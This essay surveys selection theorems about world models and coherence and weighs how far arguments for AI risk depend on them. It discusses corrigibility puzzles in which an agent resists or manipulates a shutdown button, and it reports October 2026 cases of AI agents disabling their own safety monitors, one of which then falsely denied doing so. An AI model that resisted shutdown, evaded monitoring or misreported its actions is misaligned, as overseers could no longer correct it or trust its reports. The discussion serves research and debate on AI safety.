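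Wentworth treats coherence theorems as an existing but flawed example of selection theorems. The candidates are betting strategies, the selection pressure is the loss from dominated strategies, and the environment is a set of bets. The resulting structure is a utility function and a set of probabilities. He admits that such an agent affects the world only through bets with predefined outcomes. The theorems also show only that the agent behaves as if it had this structure.

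The coherence argument has a weak step. Wentworth reasons that we should expect selection to favour a strategy that strictly dominates another, all else equal. But some inconsistencies barely reduce performance, and agents with preferential gaps can avoid dominated strategies. In a later review, a commenter on *Selection Theorems* also objected that coherence theorems assume preferences that are complete, never change and don't depend on the past. Because these theorems assume an agent with preferences, they can't show that selection produces one. The same commenter doubted that "agent" was the right category, since a language model trained only to predict text is powerful but doesn't fit the usual description of an agent.

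### The Good Regulator theorem

The best-known early result of this kind is about models of the world rather than goals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the two have the same structure. If so, building a good controller requires building a model of the system it controls.

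The usual example, as in *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, is a thermostat that responds to changes in the temperature outside. Conant and Ashby's regulator tries to make the result as predictable as possible, which means minimizing its entropy:

$$-\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z).$$

Suppose half the days are warm, and the room is always at 20 degrees on warm days. On cold days the thermostat chooses at random, with equal probability, between a setting that gives 20 degrees and one that gives 18. The room is at 20 degrees three quarters of the time, and the entropy of its temperature is 0.81 bits. If the thermostat always used the 20-degree setting on cold days, the entropy would be 0. Randomizing between settings that give different temperatures never helps, and randomizing between settings that give the same temperature is an unnecessary complication. The best and simplest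 regulator therefore uses one setting for each state of the system.

That is all the theorem establishes, and Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, also from 2021, Wentworth says their paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" he has seen on a mathematics paper. By their definition, a device that copies the outside temperature onto a dial could be a model of the weather. So could a thermostat that never changes its setting, if the room is well enough insulated. The proof also assumes that the regulator observes the system's state directly, so the regulator doesn't have to infer it.

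In Wentworth's repair, the regulator has to store information because it learns its goal only later. Suppose a robot observes the weather in the morning and finds out its job in the afternoon. If the only possible job is to guess whether it will rain, the robot needs to remember only whether rain was more likely than not. If the job might instead be to decide whether to cover some goods outside, and the robot doesn't yet know which goods, it has to remember the probability of rain. It should cover violins even if the chance is 5%, but firewood only if the chance is at least 70%. If a red sky and an east wind both mean a 40% chance, it doesn't need to remember which of them it observed.

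In general, a regulator has to store exactly the probabilities that its early observations support if it meets these conditions:

- It makes optimal decisions.
- It receives information in at least two rounds.
- It stores as little as possible between rounds.
- Its later tasks are varied enough that, for any two different sets of probabilities, at least one task has different best actions.

This theorem is much better because it requires the regulator to contain something that deserves to be called a model. But a robot with plenty of memory could keep a photograph of the sky and calculate a probability only when it needed one. Trained systems also aren't optimal, and nobody requires them to store as little as possible.

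### Coping with changes in the environment

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, require the agent to perform well after changes to its environment, rather than limiting its memory. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment, and who can't learn the new job by trial and error.

Suppose patients with a fever usually have an infection, and a doctor scores a point for each patient they correctly label as infected or not. Everyone on a new ward has taken a drug that lowers fever. If infections cause fever, the drug leaves the number of infections unchanged, but if fever makes people more vulnerable to infection, there will be fewer infections. Records from the old ward may fit both explanations equally well, so a doctor who can label the new patients accurately must know which causes which.

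The theorem requires this kind of robustness on a very large scale. The agent must perform well after every "local intervention", which fixes, shifts or flips a variable without regard to any other variable, and after every random mixture of such interventions. The agent knows which change has happened. For each change $\sigma$, the expected utility of its policy $\pi_\sigma$ can fall short of the best possible by at most $\delta$, which is called the regret:

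$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U] - \delta.$$

If $\delta$ is 0, the agent's decisions are enough to recover every causal link and probability among the variables that influence its utility. This holds for almost all environments in which the best decision depends on the probabilities, and the exceptions require finely tuned parameters. If $\delta$ is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it, and weak causal links may be missed. Richens and Everitt prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

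The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose 30% of patients on the new ward are infected, but we don't know this. We ask the doctor to label a patient about whom they know nothing except that there is a probability $q$ that a laboratory accident has infected them. The total probability of infection is

$$q + 0.3(1-q),$$

which reaches one half when $q$ is 2/7. If the doctor switches from "not infected" to "infected" at that point, we can work backwards and recover the 30%.

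Richens and Everitt tested how their method's errors depended on regret, using 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables and a yes-or-no decision. A real doctor copes with far fewer changes than the theorem requires. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent like this doctor would still reveal some causal knowledge, but less than a complete model.

The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment variables that matter to its utility. It therefore covers classification and prediction but not the Markov decision processes of the power-seeking theorems. An agent in this setting can't gather resources, so we can't learn from its behaviour whether it would if it could. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a paper that, judging by its title, extends the theorem to "mediation", meaning decisions that do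 affect the environment.

### Achieving many goals

The theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents whose actions do affect the environment. The environment is an MDP without rewards. It has finitely many states, its transition probabilities don't change over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state, never acts randomly, and receives a goal from outside. A goal is a sequence of things to achieve, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the length of its longest sequence.

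The agent must achieve every goal up to depth $n$ with at least $1-\delta$ times the highest possible probability of success. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.25, the agent must succeed at least 60% of the time. We can then use its choices to estimate the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state, with an error of at most

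$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof again uses a switch. Suppose we want to know how often a sticky door opens when a robot pushes it. The robot must press a red or blue button and then push the door ten times. It achieves its goal if it pressed red and the door opened at most $r$ times, or if it pressed blue and the door opened more than $r$ times. The robot can't change how often the door opens, so its only important decision is which button to press.

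If the door opens 70% of the time, then in ten pushes it has a 65% chance of opening more than 6 times and a 38% chance of opening more than 7 times. A perfect agent therefore presses blue when $r$ is 6 or less and red when $r$ is 7 or more. The estimate is the midpoint, 6.5 out of 10, or 65%. With a hundred pushes, the agent switches to red at 70, so the estimate is 69.5%.

A longer goal therefore allows a better estimate. For an event with a probability of 0.5 and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.1 at depth 51 and 0.05 at depth 201. An agent that does only half as well as possible needs about twice the depth for the same guarantee. The guarantee is weak for rare events. At depth 201, it allows an error of about 0.003 for an event with a probability of 0.001, which is three times the true value, so the agent may know very little about the event.

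Short-sighted agents are an exception. Suppose a robot has to open a door on its next step. If it pushes rather than pulls, we learn only that pushing is at least as likely to work. Pushing might always work or never work, as long as pulling works no better. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind needn't reveal anything about any single probability through its behavior. A world model becomes necessary only when goals take several steps.

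They tested a simpler version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities, with ten agents for each amount of training.

| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's standard, yet the method still worked well on average. Richens and colleagues had built the agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that we can recover a model by watching an agent's choices, but it doesn't test whether an agent built without this design would develop one.

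This theorem avoids the problem that Shah found with utility functions. Richens and colleagues point out that a representation theorem like Savage's may assign beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing. Their theorem assumes that the agent succeeds in its actual environment, so the recovered model has to match that environment.

But they prove only that the agent's policy contains the information, and they say explicitly that this doesn't show the agent uses it to plan. A huge book listing the right button for every goal would also pass the test, since we could work out the door's behaviour from its entries. The term "world model" can obscure this difference because people use it loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists uses of the term ranging from video generators to learned simulators, and adds that even a policy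 can count as implicitly containing a model.

### Weaker assumptions in 2026

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that act randomly, provided $\delta$ is below one half. This method requires the limit because an agent that chose its button by tossing a coin would succeed half the time, and so at least half as often as the best possible agent, but its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that, for agents that don't act randomly, goals with only two alternative sequences are enough, and the error then falls faster as depth increases.

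In the extension to agents that can't see the full state, a robot with no working sensors can achieve the door goal as often as any other robot, an odd consequence that Cifuentes acknowledges. The robot presses a button and then moves at random. Since there is no deadline, it will eventually push the door ten times. It still has to press the right button, so its choice reveals how the door behaves, but it may never know whether it succeeded. If the goals concerned what the robot observes, the robot could be optimal without knowing anything about the door. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

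The guarantee in the 2025 theorem also depends on the agent's worst performance on any goal, which real agents would rarely pass. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, uses average performance instead. Suppose the better of two opposite bets wins with probability $\tfrac12 + m$, and the agent chooses the worse one with probability $w$. Its regret, now measured as a share of the best possible success rate, is

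$$w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

If the better bet wins 80% of the time and the agent chooses wrongly 10% of the time, it succeeds 74% of the time and its regret is 7.5%. An agent with low regret therefore rarely chooses wrongly when one bet is clearly better, but it may do almost anything when the odds are nearly even.

For agents that see only part of the state, Nayebi proves that such bets needn't reveal the agent's probabilities. An agent that thinks rain has a 60% chance bets the same way as one that thinks it has a 90% chance. To tell them apart, we can ask the agent to choose between betting on rain and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and repeat this with $K$ different lotteries. The average squared error of the resulting probability estimates is then at most $2\bar\delta + 1/(4K^2)$, where $\bar\delta$ is the average regret. With ten lotteries and an agent with zero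 regret, the typical error is at most 0.05. The varied goods in the rain example serve the same purpose as these lotteries.

Nayebi also proves that some agents need memory. Suppose two floors of a building have identical corridors, but the charger is on the left on one floor and on the right on the other. A robot that doesn't remember which floor it is on must often go the wrong way on at least one of them. Unlike Wentworth's repair, this result doesn't require perfect decisions or minimal storage.

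All of these agents face many different tests, but an agent with a single goal may need to know much less. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, call the goals in the 2025 theorem unnatural, because succeeding at them amounts to modelling individual transition probabilities. They consider an agent that maximizes one fixed reward function, and ask how much we learn about an unknown environment by finding out which policy is optimal in it.

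With $n$ states and $m$ actions, there are $m^n$ policies that always take the same action in the same state. Each is equally likely to be optimal before we learn which one is, because swapping the effects of two actions gives another environment that is just as likely. Learning the optimal policy therefore provides exactly $n\log_2 m$ bits of information about the environment. This amount is the same for every reward function that doesn't value all states equally. For an environment the size of the one in Richens and colleagues' experiment, it is about 46 bits, while fully specifying the dynamics can take up to 1,900 separate numbers. So an agent can be perfect at one task even if its policy contains only a very small part of a world model.

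### Goals and power

Both of Richens's theorems derive a model from an agent's policy and goal, so the derivation fails if we don't know the goal. For example, a robot that presses the red button may expect the door to stick and want to succeed, or expect the door to open and want to fail. Richens and colleagues compare their method with planning, which derives a policy from a model and a goal, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which derives a goal from a policy and a model.

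The agents in the 2025 theorem also adopt any new goal they are given, which makes them an extreme case of the retargetable systems that Turner and Tadepalli studied. An agent with a strong goal of its own might refuse some instructions and so fail the test. Competence at many goals is therefore not evidence that an agent has a single stable goal, although an agent with such a goal could still show this competence if obeying instructions served that goal.

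The assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other excludes a shutdown state that it can never leave, which was the main case the power-seeking theorems were applied to. Under this assumption, an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward can do equally well from every state, so every state has the same POWER. A theorem that covered permanent losses would need a different argument for what good performance requires inside the agent, because the agent couldn't repeat an action as often as the current proof requires.

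Nayebi comes closest to deriving something like an internal drive. If hidden conditions change which bet is best, a successful agent has to track them, and Nayebi compares the variables that do this to emotions that influence behaviour across many tasks. But a heating system that stores whether it is in summer or winter mode also has such a variable. The theorem explains why the agent needs these variables to do well on its tests, and it doesn't imply that the agent wants anything outside those tests.

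When Wentworth proposed the programme, his questions for future theorems included whether an agent has goals at all and whether agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like internal structure. His later toy coherence theorem derives values for final states, but only for an agent that steers towards such states. Harwood and colleagues still treat world models as one component of the "agent-like structure problem", and make no claim about the form a model takes inside the agent. None of these results shows that selection gives an agent a stable goal of its own or a drive for power.

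These theorems give some support to an earlier step in Carlsmith's argument, about systems that plan using an accurate model of the world. A system that can achieve a wide range of many-step goals must at least contain the information in such a model. Richens and colleagues see this as useful for safety, because people might be able to extract the model and use it to check the system's plans. But Carlsmith's argument also requires the system to consult its model and to have objectives that gaining control would help it achieve.

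As Nayebi states, good performance doesn't require an agent to make distinctions that its goals never test, and this limit would also apply to stronger theorems of the same kind. Suppose one cleaning robot follows instructions and has no other aim, while another follows them only because it expects its owners to replace it if it doesn't. If the two make the same choices in every test, we can recover the same world model from both.

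## Whether the informal arguments depend on the theorems

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people will by default lose control of superhuman AI if anyone builds it (AI Frontiers, *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, 2025). The main argument in the book's online supplement draws on evolution, medicine and engineering, and cites no theorem about coherence or power. Pessimists like Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore reply that their case never depended on a proof, so a gap in one can't refute it. Whether this reply works depends on what they used the formal work for.

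### What the pessimists used the formal work for

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky aims to explain why people should use expected utility "by default" when they think about advanced AI. A default can have exceptions, so this claim is weaker than the one Thornley attacked, though the essay makes both.

Wentworth is more explicit. In his review of the essay, he wrote that the real justification for expected utility maximization is that many different theorems, along with some empirical results, point in a similar direction, rather than any particular theorem. He thought nobody had yet found the "real" coherence theorem, and he supplied a counterexample to the existing ones. An idealized financial market wastes nothing and nobody can exploit it, but it need not behave like a single expected utility maximizer. He guessed that the right theorem would describe a market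 of such maximizers.

When many results reach the same conclusion from different assumptions, their agreement is good evidence for it. But the complete class theorem and Savage's theorem both assume complete preferences, so their agreement gives us no extra reason to believe in completeness.

Other people treated the mathematics as close to a proof. Shah told Wentworth that, before writing his 2018 critique, he had heard the von Neumann–Morgenstern argument misused "all the time". He added that one talk on the subject often misled people, including him, into thinking that AI risk followed from a few simple axioms. So the pessimists' reply describes Wentworth's position accurately, but not how everyone understood the theorems.

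Yudkowsky and Soares describe a different use of formal work in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, a page of the supplement that the online post *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reprints. A corrigible AI is one that lets its developers correct it or switch it off. The simplest version of the problem has two utility functions, $U_1$ for following instructions and $U_2$ for shutting down cleanly, and a button that should switch the agent from one to the other. An agent that maximizes $U_1$ will try to stop anyone from pressing the button, because a press leads to less of what it currently wants. The obvious repair is to give it a single function that covers both cases:

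$$V = \begin{cases} U_1 & \text{if nobody has pressed the button} \\ U_2 & \text{if somebody has.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the agent expects a score of 6 if it carries on and 10 if it shuts down. It now wants someone to press the button, and might frighten its user into doing so. We can rescale $U_2$ so that shutting down is also worth 6, which makes the agent indifferent. But if a delivery then goes wrong and the agent expects only 4 from carrying on, it wants the button pressed again. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the next proposal in effect makes the agent believe that nobody can ever press the button, and this brings back, in another form, the incentive to frighten people.

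They ran workshops on the problem, and none of the mathematicians who came had a really good solution. They complain that people saw these simple puzzles and concluded, "They expect AI to be simple and mathematical." They used the puzzles because, if there were a natural design for an AI that lets people fix their mistakes, a simple version of it might be found in a toy model. Difficulties in the toy model suggest difficulties in reality, where the extra complications won't make the problem easier.

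That last step is weaker than it looks because real systems, though possibly more complicated than the toy agent, may lack the feature that causes its trouble. The agent in the puzzle has a single utility function, so it can always compare being shut down with carrying on. Thornley proposes training agents that can't make this comparison. One commenter on the post similarly argues that the pessimists' original paper on corrigibility considers only expected utility maximizers, and that only weak arguments support that restriction. Another thinks that an older idea called utility indifference, with a known correction, already solves the narrow problem of switching between $U_1$ and $U_2$.

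According to an early draft of the supplement, which the post also quotes, the technical intuitions gained from this work were "the real reason" for the pessimists' especially strong confidence. A commenter thought it crazy to rely on intuitions others can't inspect when the subject is human extinction. The reply was that experts often have such intuitions, and that nobody needs to share them to think building superintelligence now would be reckless. That seems fair, but it means the theorems matter more to the pessimists' confidence than to their argument. If capable agents need not maximize expected utility, then years of failing to make expected utility maximizers corrigible are weaker evidence about the systems people will build.

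### The argument from hard tasks

Soares gave the argument without theorems in a 2023 essay, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. It goes roughly like this:

1. Difficult long-term projects run into obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. A system that reliably completes such projects must find ways round the obstacles and keep returning to the same target.
3. To do that is to "want" the target, in a sense that concerns only behaviour.
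4. The target may differ from the one its developers intended.
5. If the developers then try to shut the system down, they are one more obstacle.

The second step is hard to deny. Suppose a project involves 50 separate obstacles, and failing at any one ends it. A system with a 90% chance of overcoming each one finishes the project about one time in 200, while a system with a 99% chance finishes about 60% of the time. A system that turned to something new after every setback would have almost no chance of finishing.

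Soares's definition of wanting doesn't require a utility function. He says a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. He borrows an example from Yudkowsky: nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and filled itself with apples. An agent with preferential gaps can want things in this sense. It might have no preference between the egg and the album and still be very persistent about getting one of them.

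For the fourth step, Soares points to evolution. Early humans behaved as though they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, but they wanted good food, warmth and admiring friends. The difference became obvious only when people invented birth control. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that persistence can help a system do well in training even if it pursues something slightly different from what the training rewards.

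They are less sure how much persistence any particular task needs. They allow that an AI might cure Alzheimer's disease without much, if a simple drug works and the AI has good intuitions about drugs. They think cancer is more likely to require a persistent, strategic system, and ageing more likely still. A commenter on Soares's essay questioned one of his examples, a long series of books with a lot of foreshadowing, because a writer can decide what will happen, write it down, and include hints on the way. Some long tasks may therefore be a series of short ones, with a plan written at the start.

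Most of the disagreement is about the fifth step. A good chess program wins from many positions and against almost any defence, so it wants checkmate in Soares's sense. It doesn't try to stop anyone from unplugging the computer, because it deals only with obstacles on the board. Similarly, an accountant may spend days looking for a missing receipt and never consider forging one. Whether an AI system treats its developers as an obstacle depends on which obstacles it has learned to overcome and what else it wants.

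A later review of Soares's essay makes this point in more detail. The reviewer agrees that persistence and "wanting" go together, but lists three ways the outcome might still be safe. The system could want to act with integrity more than it wants to complete the task. Its wants could be structured so that turning against people doesn't seem attractive in new situations. Or people could choose not to build systems that pursue long-term goals on their own, despite the commercial pressure to build them.

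Yudkowsky and Soares answer the first two in *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*. They argue that the same thinking that lets a system find a clever way round a technical problem also lets it find ways round a programmer's restrictions. Developers can try to make those restrictions an exception, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect such exceptions to be fragile, and more so as the system becomes more intelligent. This is a prediction about how training generalizes, which the theorems about permutations left out. Experiments can provide evidence about it, so it is more useful to debate than the number of possible reward functions.

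### Amodei's objection

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, criticized this way of arguing in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He takes the risk of power-seeking seriously, but he thinks that people who consider disaster inevitable mistake a "vague conceptual argument" about incentives for a proof. In his experience, neat stories about AI often turn out to be wrong, and people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often. He argues that one of the most important hidden assumptions is that a model pursues one coherent, narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have found its models to be far more psychologically complex.

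Gallow, who found only weak support for instrumental convergence in decision theory, also calls for empirical work. Without a theorem, terms like "goal" and "obstacle" have no fixed meaning, so their meanings can shift during the argument. Soares's definition covers both the chess program and a system that resists its developers, but it doesn't specify how many kinds of obstacle a system must be able to overcome before shutdown becomes one of them.

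Some replies to Amodei were about tone. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected to Amodei's suggestion that people who warn of extinction sound religious, and to his use of "autonomy" where others would write "AI takeover". A more substantial reply came from a commenter who argued that instrumental convergence describes what happens in markets, biology, computer security and other competitive settings, and isn't a speculation about AI. The commenter said current AI systems don't show it because they aren't yet very powerful. If a system never develops it, the commenter wrote, either that system won't be powerful enough for what people want, or someone else can build a more powerful one that does develop it.

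Another commenter replied that a programming agent may understand that taking over the world would improve its chances of finishing a piece of software and still just write the code, because training shaped it to write code, not to maximize the probability that the software exists. People, too, can find an argument sound without feeling moved by it. The commenter admitted that humans show both patterns. Getting to the Moon requires reasoning backwards from the goal, but experts in established fields mostly see what to do without working it out from first principles.

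The reply about competition is better than the reply about power. The possibility of a stronger system is a reason to worry about what other developers will do, but it doesn't show that the system someone builds will seek power. As the second commenter noted, the worry about other developers is a different argument from the one Amodei was addressing. Amodei's objection works well against anyone who claims certainty, but less well against Soares, who called his essay "vague" in its first line and needs only the claim that persistence tends to spread to new obstacles.

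### What a failed formalization shows

When a formalization of an informal argument goes wrong, the problem may be in the argument or in the formalization. The dispute over completeness revealed that "coherent" is ambiguous: it can mean either that an agent avoids dominated strategies or that it maximizes expected utility. By contrast, POWER implies that anyone who could buy the winning lottery ticket is powerful. This is a problem with the model, because the ordinary idea of power doesn't imply that.

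People disagree about how much the known failures of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms matter. In the discussion of corrigibility, one defender compared the axioms to Newton's theory of gravity, which has known flaws but which nobody would throw out. Critics replied that Newton's theory is very accurate in everyday life and that physicists know where it breaks down. The axioms describe people, companies and language models badly, and nobody has a simple rule for when to trust them. One commenter said that strong support would consist of perhaps twenty papers, each relaxing the assumptions in a different way, with impossibility theorems and a full account of how to evade them. This standard is sensible, and the existing work on corrigibility is far from meeting it.

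### Two episodes from October 2026

Observations of real systems can bear on the argument from hard tasks without any theorem. ABC News (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, reported that OpenAI's agents had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. According to The Korea Times, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), an agent switched off security alerts on 3 October while fixing a testing system. Three days later, another removed its own monitor during a coding job and then told the human programmer that it hadn't. OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, which exposed a gap in its oversight. The company said it didn't yet have a satisfying explanation for the agents' behaviour.

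A pessimist can read both episodes as the fifth step of Soares's argument on a small scale. Safeguards failed while the agents worked on their tasks, even though nobody had given them a goal of escaping oversight. The false denial is especially worrying on this reading, because people can't correct a problem they don't know about.

A sceptic can point out that OpenAI hasn't determined whether its agents were evading monitoring or following instructions too zealously. Its staff had told the first agent not to send messages on the workplace chat app, so it may have switched off the alerts to obey. Removing a monitor while copying code could also have been carelessness, followed by an inaccurate report. The sceptic can also cite Anthropic's assessment of some earlier incidents in which Claude took offensive actions during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic judged these actions misaligned, but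 found that Claude never stopped trying to solve the assigned exercise, never tried to hide the evidence and sometimes tried to stop the task. However, when researchers edited a transcript in one test to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still went ahead, while acknowledging that real harm was more likely.

Critics complain that pessimists count every misbehaving model as confirmation and, when someone finds a simpler explanation, say their theory was only about superintelligence. Pessimists complain in turn that good behaviour in an obviously artificial test shows little about what a model would do when the stakes are real. OpenAI's cases avoid that problem, since they happened during ordinary internal work. To decide between the two readings, we'd want to know how often agents weaken monitoring that isn't in their way. If they weaken it only when it interferes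 with a task, they are treating it as an obstacle, and clearer instructions or better training might teach them not to. Neither overzealous obedience nor persistence would explain why an agent weakened monitoring that didn't interfere with its task.
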